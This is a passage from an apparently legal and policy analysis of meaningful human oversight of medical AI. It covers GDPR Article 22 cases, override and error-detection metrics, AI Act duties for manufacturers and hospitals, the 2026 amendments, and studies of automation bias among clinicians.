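In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied with the judgment and owed €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days (WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023)). The Dutch authority has since fined Uber over automated suspensions and deactivations between 2018 and 2022, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. In a newer collective claim, the foundation WIE International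 argues that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation also violate Article 22, which would extend the dispute from dismissals to everyday decisions.

Public bodies have also had trouble proving that human intervention is meaningful. In August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked the Dutch tax office for a plan to ensure, among other things, that selecting someone as a risk has significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention. According to the published response of the tax office, the Belastingdienst, the authority was concerned that such intervention did not always take place, or that the office could not yet demonstrate it. In Austria, an administrative court ruled in 2023 that a controller must train and instruct its staff not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft cites this ruling to support its section on training.

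### What an override rate can prove

A simple way to check whether human review has any effect is to count how often reviewers change the system's result. This override rate appears in the EDPS checklist and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), in the final Dutch guidance. The Dutch draft describes it only as a starting point for further investigation.

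Suppose the software rates 10,000 scans as suspicious or normal and is wrong on 5% of them, or 500. The radiologist overrides 0.5% of the results, or 50. Even if every override is right, 450 of the 500 errors remain. The share of errors that a reviewer catches cannot be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate, which is 10% in this example.

A low override rate can therefore prove that review is failing, but only if the hospital knows the software's error rate. If the software were wrong on just 0.5% of scans, the same 50 overrides could have caught every error. The manufacturer's published error rate may not be a good substitute, because the hospital's patients and scanners may differ from those in the manufacturer's tests.

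A high override rate proves much less, as the radiologist can also replace a correct result with a wrong one.

| Overrides | Correct overrides | AI errors that remain | New errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 50 | 50 | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 500 |

In the last row, the radiologist overrides exactly as many results as the software gets wrong, yet the patients are no better off on average than they would be without review.

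The total also doesn't show which errors the radiologist catches. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 patients have a tumour, and the software misses 10 of them and raises 490 false alarms, so it is still wrong on 500 scans. In arrangement B, the radiologist sees only the 580 scans that the software rates suspicious and correctly dismisses all 490 false alarms. The radiologist has then overridden 84% of the results on the screen and corrected 98% of the software's errors, but all 10 missed tumours remain undetected.

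The same caution applies to agreement rates, which measure how often people do not override a system. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this rate as a reason to ask whether the officers judged for themselves, but acknowledges that the rate may reflect trust in the tool.

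A better measure is the error detection rate, the share of the system's errors that reviewers correct. To calculate it, the hospital needs an independent source of right answers. For example, other radiologists could reread a sample without seeing the AI's result. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate for auditing decision logs. In the example above, a random 10% of the 10,000 scans would contain about 49 of the false alarms but on average only one of the missed tumours, so random sampling works much less well for the rare errors that matter most than for common ones.

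Hospitals could also plant errors. Baggage-screening software already inserts fictional threats into X-ray images and immediately shows security staff whether they caught them. The Dutch authority calls the equivalent for algorithms "mystery shopping". A hospital might take 40 old scans with confirmed tumours, label them "normal" and mix them into the radiologists' work. If the radiologists found the tumours in 30 of them, the detection rate would be 75%, though with so few scans the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. The planted scans would have to resemble the software's real mistakes, since finding obvious tumours proves little. The hospital would also have to keep the test scans out of real patients' records and make sure they did not delay anyone's diagnosis.

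### The humanwashing objection

Some critics doubt that tests of human involvement can show more than the appearance of involvement. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing in *Humanwashing*, because it makes a system look as good as possible without revealing what the human does.

Part of their argument concerns the metaphor of a "human in the loop". In a robot's control loop, information flows from the sensors to a controller, and instructions flow back to the machine. A person in that loop controls something. In most decision systems, data go in and a decision comes out, with no return path. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means only keeping them informed, so the label can suggest control where a person merely receives information.

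Wilson and colleagues also draw on the policy researcher Ben Green, who finds no empirical evidence that requiring human oversight improves decisions. Green argues that such policies make it easier for public agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with losses mainly in decision tasks. This undermines the assumption that adding a person always makes a system safer. It doesn't show that radiologists should stop reviewing scans, because a combination can be worse than the AI alone and still better than the radiologist alone.

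IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, its makers relied on oncologists to catch unsafe recommendations, but many oncologists lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge them. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should not rely on human review in this way. If a system needs frequent intervention to avoid harm, the organisation should deal with the risks before putting it into operation.

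Defenders of the regulators' tests can reply that outsiders can audit human review when it is documented and measured. An auditor can examine reading times, logged overrides and results on planted errors, but cannot verify a human in the loop from a brochure that promises one. The *Uber* ruling supports this reply, because the court asked for evidence of the company's claim that people had reviewed its decisions and found too little.

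The reply is convincing for only some of the tests. Most items on the EDPS checklist concern preparation, such as training, job descriptions and escalation procedures. A hospital could complete all of these and still have radiologists who miss most of the software's errors. Override rates are easy to manipulate, because a radiologist under pressure to show independence can reverse a few borderline results each day. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft also warns that monitoring may make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. The share of planted errors that a reviewer catches is harder to fake and comes closest to measuring what patients need from a reviewer.

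Even a reliable detection rate measures a department's overall performance, so a patient cannot use it to find out whether anyone examined their scan with care. For that, the patient would need the record of the individual reading, including who did it, how long it took and whether the radiologist saw the AI's rating first.

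## The AI Act's human oversight duties for manufacturers and hospitals

Under the GDPR, human involvement matters mainly because it determines whether Article 22 applies. The AI Act requires human oversight directly, but only for high-risk systems. It sets separate duties for the manufacturer (the provider) and the hospital (the deployer), and for medical devices these start in August 2028.

### How medical software becomes high-risk

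The AI Act has two routes into the high-risk class. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording of both. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

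The Medical Device Regulation, one of these laws, puts software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. To sell devices in those classes, manufacturers need a certificate from a notified body, which is an independent testing organisation. The chest-scan software is therefore high-risk in all three arrangements, even when a radiologist reads every scan.

AI built into a larger device counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component. Since July 2026 the Act has excluded components that serve only convenience, efficiency or performance, unless their failure would endanger health. A function that sharpens a scanner's images improves performance, but it would still be high-risk if it could erase a small tumour from the picture, because such a failure would endanger patients.

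The other route, under Article 6(2), covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include ranking emergency patients and assessing whether people are eligible for public health services. A provider can avoid the high-risk label for a listed use if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption never applies to profiling, which under the GDPR includes the automated evaluation of a person's health. Software that predicts how urgently a caller needs an ambulance evaluates the caller's health, so its provider could hardly use the exemption. Software that only sorts calls by language could probably qualify.

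Some triage software is also a medical device that needs outside certification, which makes it high-risk by both routes. Its provider follows the certification procedure for devices. The Act does not expressly state which of the two starting dates applies to this software, but the earlier one seems to apply, because the software has a listed use whether or not it is also a device.

### Software outside the high-risk class

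Manufacturers may certify class I devices themselves, so AI in this class does not meet the second condition of Article 6(1). An example is an app that predicts a user's fertile days to help with conception. Software without a medical purpose, such as a program that books appointments, is not a medical device.

General chatbots are a more important gap. A doctor who types a patient's symptoms into one is using it for diagnosis, but its intended purpose depends on what the provider says about it. If the provider never mentions medicine in its documents or advertising, the chatbot is not a medical device, and neither the manufacturer's nor the hospital's oversight duties apply. A company that advertised its chatbot to doctors as a diagnostic aid would find it much harder to deny a medical purpose, even if its terms of use excluded medical use.

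A hospital can also create a high-risk system. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations. A hospital that made a chatbot its official tool for reading scan reports and proposing diagnoses could become responsible for the design, documentation and certification of a medical device. A single doctor privately using a chatbot this way probably does not change the system's intended purpose, though the article does not specify how formal the change must be.

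This gives companies a reason not to state a medical purpose. OpenEvidence, a clinical decision support tool that 65% of US physicians reportedly use, has left the European market, citing the AI Act, according to ICT&health's *US medical AI tools can't simply be transplanted to Europe*. Doctors who would have used it may instead turn to a general chatbot, which is not subject to comparable duties and may be less suitable for the task.

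### What the manufacturer must build in

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the software or specify them for the hospital to carry out. Article 14(4) lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

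Under point (a), they must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies. The instructions for the chest-scan software might explain that it often misses tumours behind the heart. If the software displayed the share of scans it rates suspicious each week, they could notice a sudden drop after the hospital changes its scanner.

Point (b) requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, known as automation bias. This requirement is modest, because a radiologist can know about the bias and still follow a wrong rating. A compliance guide for healthcare facilities, *The EU AI Act*, also warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept the AI's conclusion when it matches one's own first impression. Article 14 does not mention confirmation bias, though it could be just as harmful when the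 radiologist and the software overlook the same tumour.

Point (c) requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly. If the software gives a scan a score of 0.8, a radiologist needs to know whether this means an 80% probability of cancer or is only a value on the manufacturer's own scale.

Point (d) lets them decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Software that locked a report after rating the scan normal would not meet this requirement.

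Under point (e), they must be able to intervene or stop the system in a safe state. In radiology, stopping the software is safe only if the waiting scans go to a person. If the scans stayed in a queue that nobody checked, patients with urgent findings would be worse off than before.

The product must make all of these abilities possible. A manufacturer can comply with Article 14 even if the radiologists who buy its software never override its output, so much of the practical protection depends on the hospital.

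### What the hospital must do

Article 26(1) requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. Under Article 26(2), they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The provision does not mention time, but "support" could reasonably include a workload that leaves time to look at the scan. A patient or an authority would have to argue for that reading.

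Under Article 26(3), hospitals remain free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A hospital can decide which radiologist supervises the software and on which shift, but it cannot drop a measure that the instructions require.

Article 26(4) requires hospitals to ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the manufacturer designed the software for adults, the hospital should not send it children's scans. Radiologists cannot compensate by checking the output more carefully, because the published error rates do not apply to children.

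Article 26(5) requires hospitals to monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority. They must also immediately report any serious incident they discover. Serious incidents include malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to a person's health, so a missed tumour could qualify if the delay seriously harmed the patient.

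The individual radiologist is usually not the deployer. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, an ethics article on AI-assisted care, the institution assigns oversight to the clinician, who is not directly regulated and depends on a system that neither the clinician nor, often, the institution can verify. *From European Standards to Responsible Use of AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) instead treats the physician as the deployer and criticises the provisions as too unspecific. Both descriptions can be correct, because a doctor who runs a private practice and buys the software is a deployer, while a radiologist employed by a hospital works under the hospital's authority. The 2025 article proposes that the medical profession write practical guidance, which would help both groups because Article 26 does not cover what a radiologist should do when the software and the image seem to disagree.

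#### The fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm it could cause, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints. They must then notify the supervisory authority of the results.

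Hospitals must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment only for Annex III systems. The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, which the Act's preamble links to areas such as health care. A public hospital must therefore carry out this assessment for software that ranks emergency patients but not for software that reads chest scans, even if the scans lead to decisions about cancer treatment. The hospital will normally still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR for the scan software. That assessment can cover many of the same risks, but the hospital does not routinely have to send it to an authority.

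### The duties in arrangements A and B

The same articles lead to different work in the two arrangements, because in arrangement A a radiologist reads every scan anyway.

| Task | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer defines the use | The software marks scans for a radiologist who reads them all | The software may file normal scans on its own |
| Manufacturer builds in control | The radiologist can dismiss or add a mark | Staff can also reopen filed scans and change the filing threshold |
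| Hospital assigns oversight | Radiologists who read the scans | The same radiologists, plus someone responsible for the filed scans |
| Hospital monitors errors | It compares the marks with the radiologists' reports | It also has to arrange extra readings of filed scans |
| Hospital stops the software | Radiologists continue without marks | Radiologists must take over every scan |

Monitoring is much harder in arrangement B. In A, each radiologist's report is a check on the software, though an imperfect one if the radiologist saw the mark first. In B, nobody gives a second opinion on the filed scans unless the hospital pays for one.

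Suppose the software processes 10,000 scans in a month, files 9,420 of them as normal and misses ten tumours among those. Radiologists reread a random 5% of the filed scans. This sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of the ten missed tumours. If a new scanner doubled the number of misses to 20, the chance would still be about 36%. The hospital could therefore learn very little from a month in which the sample contained no missed tumours. Comparing filed scans with later cancer diagnoses would reveal more errors, but too late for many of the patients.

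Stopping the software is also harder in B. A hospital that has reduced its radiology staff because the software files most of the scans may be unable to read them all when it has to suspend the system. Patients would then have to wait, even though the stop button works. Such a hospital needs a plan for getting the scans read, for example an agreement with another radiology department.

### Whether Article 14 permits arrangement B

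Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices, and no court has decided whether it allows software to file scans without a radiologist. Its wording supports arguments on both sides.

The best argument for permitting medical AI to operate without a person confirming each result comes from Article 14(5). For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Legislators could have required human confirmation for medical software too, but they did not. Article 14(3) also adjusts oversight to the system's "level of autonomy", which would make little sense if a person had to confirm every result.

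An opponent would rely on Article 14(4)(d), under which overseers must be able to override the output "in any particular situation". When the software misses a tumour in arrangement B, no radiologist knows there is anything to override. Article 14(2) also requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health. The most obvious risk of this software is a missed tumour, and B removes the person who might have noticed it.

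The defender can answer that Article 14(4) requires only that people are "enabled" to override the output, not that they look at every result. A radiologist who can open any filed scan and reverse its rating has that ability, even if they don't use it for a particular patient. The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" also allows different forms of supervision. This answer is probably right on the wording, so Article 14 does not prohibit arrangement B as such.

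But it probably does prohibit a bare version of arrangement B, in which the software files scans and nobody checks them afterwards. The more autonomous the system, the stronger the oversight must be. Measures could include a cautious threshold for filing, regular readings of filed scans, a way to withdraw results already sent, and a person with the authority to return all scans to radiologists. How many scans a hospital would have to recheck remains open, and that number would determine whether the supervision is more than a formality.

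A hospital that uses B outside the software's intended purpose also breaches Article 26(1), however good the supervision is. It might even become the provider under Article 25(1)(b), which covers substantial modifications of high-risk systems, including changes to the purpose for which the system was assessed. Changing only the radiologists' schedule may not count as a change to the system, but reprogramming the software to send out reports by itself could well count.

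The AI Act does not affect the GDPR (Article 2(7)), so a hospital that satisfies Article 14 still needs an exception from the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions for the filed scans. National law may be stricter. In Austria, only physicians may provide medical services, and the lawyers Strahberger and Sesztak (2025) conclude in *Healthcare AI 2025* that AI tools cannot act autonomously in clinical care. On that view, an Austrian hospital could not use arrangement B, however well it supervised the software.

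### A law about clinicians that leaves out patients

Kaltenbrunner, who researches AI in health care at the University of Vienna, has examined what the AI Act adds to shared decision-making between doctors and patients. The Act regulates the clinician's role by requiring providers to make oversight possible and deployers to assign it to competent people. It does not directly address the role of patients, although the decisions are about them. The two provisions that could have given them new information, Article 26(11) on notice and Article 86 on explanations, do not cover medical devices. Duties to involve patients therefore come from medical law and, to some extent, from the GDPR.

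Kaltenbrunner also doubts that the oversight duties are entirely new. Hospitals may already have introduced some of the same measures to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR or with the duty of care in medical law. On this view, the Act matters mainly because it could lead to clearer European standards for oversight.

Article 2 includes "affected persons" among those to whom the Act applies, but the Act gives almost nothing specific to a patient whose scan the software misread. Patients benefit indirectly when a hospital trains its radiologists or suspends a faulty system. However, they cannot check whether their own hospital has done so, and Article 26 does not require it to tell them.

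The claim that hospitals already have similar duties is less convincing. Article 22 does not require a hospital to monitor software that only assists a radiologist. Courts often consider the medical duty of care only after a patient has been harmed, and they then examine what happened to that patient. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the system's performance across all patients and to stop using it when there is reason to suspect a risk. A hospital that monitored the system carefully could discover a fault before any patient complained.

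### What changed in July 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates.

| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| AI literacy, Article 4 | Since February 2025, in a softer form since 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
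| High-risk duties for medical devices under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

In December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 binds a hospital or its suppliers. The AI literacy duty does apply, and it covers all AI systems, including general chatbots that fall outside the high-risk class. Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures "to support the development" of it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could probably comply by offering a suitable course, even if some radiologists learned little from it. Once Article 26(2) applies, offering a course will not be enough for the people who oversee high-risk systems, because they must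 have the necessary competence.

#### Older systems

Article 111(2) is less noticed than the new dates but may matter more to patients. Under this provision, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the date of a model's first sale determines whether the exception applies. If a manufacturer sells one copy of its chest-scan software in July 2028, it can continue to sell the unchanged product for years without meeting Article 14. The exception covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so hospitals would not have to follow Article 26 for that product either.

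Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Whether this deadline applies to public hospitals is unclear, because the Act does not define "public authority" for this purpose. Two patients with the same scan, one in a public hospital and the other in a private clinic, could therefore have different protection after 2030. Medical software usually changes often, so many products should come under the Act. But the rule also gives manufacturers a reason to postpone major improvements that would trigger the new duties.

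#### Limits through delegated acts

The new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit certain requirements where device law already provides equivalent or better protection. By 2 August 2027, it must adopt delegated acts (detailed rules made under powers given by the legislator) that specify which systems and requirements are affected. These acts may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not the hospital's duties in Articles 26 and 27.

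The Commission could limit Article 14 for medical devices, but this would be hard to justify because the Medical Device Regulation does not explicitly require human oversight, as Brodersen and colleagues found in their comparison of the laws. The Regulation's rules on usable design and warnings might overlap with Article 14's duty to make outputs understandable, but they are not obviously equivalent to the power to override or stop the system.

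#### Missing standards

The EU delayed the high-risk duties partly because technical standards were late. Harmonised standards are prepared at the Commission's request and published in the EU's Official Journal, and a product that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Without such a standard, each manufacturer and notified body must work out for itself what "effectively overseen" means for AI that reads chest scans.

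The standards were still not available when the EU adopted the delay in July 2026. The Commission must now also request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together. It must do so "without undue delay", but there is no fixed deadline. If Kaltenbrunner is right that clearer standards are the Act's main contribution to oversight, the Act has so far contributed little. A general standard might also leave the hardest clinical questions unanswered, such as how many filed scans radiologists should reread.

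### The dispute over moving medical devices to Section B

The AI Act's requirements apply alongside existing product law for products covered by Section A of Annex I, including medical devices. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products covered by Section B, such as vehicles and aircraft. The EU is supposed to build corresponding requirements into the laws for those products instead. If medical devices were moved to Section B, they would still be called high-risk, but Articles 14 and 26 would no longer apply to them.

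The industry association MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that negotiators on the July amendment came close to moving the AI requirements for medical devices into product law. The European Parliament supported the move, but the Council wanted to keep both sets of rules and prevailed. Industrial machinery did move to Section B, after what the association describes as sustained pressure from Germany.

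The Commission's proposal of December 2025 could still lead to the same move for medical devices and laboratory tests. MedTech Europe now calls this revision of device law the "critical vehicle" for its demands.

#### The arguments

MedTech Europe argues that device law already sets rigorous safety and performance requirements, and that adding the AI Act creates complexity and paperwork without raising the standard of protection. It also argues that the addition may delay patients' access to new technology. The association wants one set of rules and one conformity assessment.

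The claim about duplication is only partly right. The AI Act already allows manufacturers to prepare a single set of technical documentation, and the AI requirements form part of the existing device assessment. But manufacturers still have to meet additional requirements and need notified bodies qualified to assess them, which is a real burden, especially while the standards are missing.

Health Action International, an organisation that campaigns on access to medicines and health technology, opposes the move. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, which van Kolfschooten wrote with two other researchers in March 2026, was aimed at the Parliament's amendments, but its four arguments apply equally to the Commission's proposal:

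- Safeguards would depend on future delegated acts and standards, while hospitals are already using the systems.
- Device law does not fully address biased training data, lack of transparency and unequal results across patient groups.
- Device law mainly regulates manufacturers, so hospitals would lose their duties to integrate and monitor AI properly and to train staff.
- Spreading AI rules across several product laws would cause fragmentation and uncertainty instead of simplifying the law.

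The argument about timing is somewhat weaker now that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties to August 2028. If corresponding rules for devices took effect by then, patients would wait no longer than under the AI Act.

The argument about hospitals is much harder to answer. When the EU moved machinery to Section B, it required the Commission to carry over the design requirements, including human oversight, and several other duties of manufacturers, but not Article 26. If medical devices followed the same model, software makers would still have to provide an override function, but the AI Act would not require hospitals to assign a competent person to use it. In a review of the reforms, van Kolfschooten and colleagues similarly warn of weaker oversight in clinical use and a high-risk label without most of the safeguards that give it meaning.

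MedTech Europe's reasons concern the manufacturer's paperwork, so they do not require this result. Legislators could move all product requirements into device law and keep the hospital's duties in the AI Act. Manufacturers would then get their single procedure, and hospitals would still be responsible for monitoring how the software performs on real patients.

#### The state of the negotiations

As of December 2026, medical devices remain in Section A. The Parliament's public health committee has approved changes that largely keep the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The member states have also taken a position on the reform. After the full Parliament's vote in December, the Parliament and the Council must still agree on a common text before anything changes for hospitals.

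TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warned in September that medical devices could leave the AI Act with little notice amid the wider reform (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). In *Medizinprodukte*, it welcomes some of the progress in the member states' position but criticises the reduction in independent testing. Its members earn money from such tests, so it has an interest in the outcome, as MedTech Europe does.

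Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the Commission's proposal would relax the classification of certain devices. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, medical software is high-risk only if it needs an outside assessment. If the reform allowed manufacturers to certify more diagnostic software themselves, that software would lose its high-risk status, and the human oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 would no longer apply to it, even if medical devices stayed in Section A of Annex I.

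## Whether clinicians catch the errors of AI systems

The legal duties on human review assume that a trained clinician who sees a wrong AI output will usually notice and correct the error. Article 14 of the AI Act lets clinicians override the software, but this helps patients only if clinicians recognise when to do so. The prohibition on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a person is meaningfully involved, which makes sense only if that person is an effective check on the software. Ankolekar argues that automation bias challenges this assumption in both laws, because a clinician who has already deferred to the software may simply pass on its conclusion.

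Researchers can test the premise by showing clinicians wrong AI results and counting how many they correct.

### Early experiments with wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from a press release by RSNA, the society that published the study (*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023).

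| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures probably overstate the danger in a real hospital. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, that it erred in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than products in use do, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment also compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions improving accuracy. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not always mean a missed cancer.

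Later that year, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from AI errors. They gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease were. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas the model had relied on.

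The researchers had also trained some models to be biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps that pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density, should have warned them, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better with heat maps. The heat maps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have made up for the whole loss of accuracy.

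Unlike either experiment, a later eye-tracking study isolated the most dangerous error in the chest-scan example, a tumour that the AI fails to mark. Ten readers from the National Health Service (NHS) in England examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. When the AI had missed the cancer, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that with AI the readers also looked at these cancers less often and more briefly. The study was small and contained unusually many AI errors. But the same readers could find most of these cancers unaided, so the AI's failure to mark them seems to have drawn the readers' attention away. In arrangement A, a patient with an unmarked tumour could therefore be worse off than in a hospital without AI.

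### Wrong advice from language models

Many doctors now also ask general language models, such as ChatGPT, for a diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

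The doctors offered sound advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger. Every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

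*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, compared doctors assisted by an AI with unassisted doctors. The AI listened to a simulated consultation and suggested diagnoses while the doctor was still asking questions. Doctors adopted its wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, but the difference from unassisted doctors was not significant. Some of the doctors who adopted a wrong diagnosis might have made a mistake without the AI, because cases that software gets wrong can also be hard for people.

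*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* is a pilot study from October 2026 in which most participants were nurses. The participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in correct ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected about one in six of the correct ones.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. This supports Cohen's comparison of AI with a doctor's other sources. The scale of the risk still differs, because one faulty AI product can mislead doctors in hundreds of hospitals on the same day.

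Results from real clinics may be more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of specialists who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of those who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two groups of notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot. But the notes would also be similar if the doctors had mostly ignored it, so the result does not show how they would respond to a wrong assessment that they had read closely.

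Even a careful clinician cannot detect some faults alone. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of life-threatening reactions to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez. Doctors saw one alert at a time and could not work out these rates at the bedside. Only monitoring across patients, of the kind Article 26 of the AI Act will require of hospitals, can find such a fault.

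### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on AI for long enough may become worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues on colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

The study covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

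The comparison was not randomised, however. Sánchez notes that the patients may have differed between the two periods, that the season or other trends may have affected the result, and that three months is too short to establish lasting harm. The doctors might also have lost concentration rather than skill, for example because an examination without the software now felt incomplete. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found no other direct study of the question, so the result has yet to be replicated, and nobody knows whether it holds for radiologists.

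Patients may still benefit while the AI is running. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, also described by Sánchez, similar software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss of skill becomes dangerous when the software is switched off. If radiologists have by then become worse at reading images unaided, the hospital's emergency plan is weaker than it appears.

### The MASAI screening trial

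The best evidence in favour of AI with human readers comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

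AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. A higher detection rate does not necessarily mean that fewer cancers were missed, because screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years after the last round.

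| Final results | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
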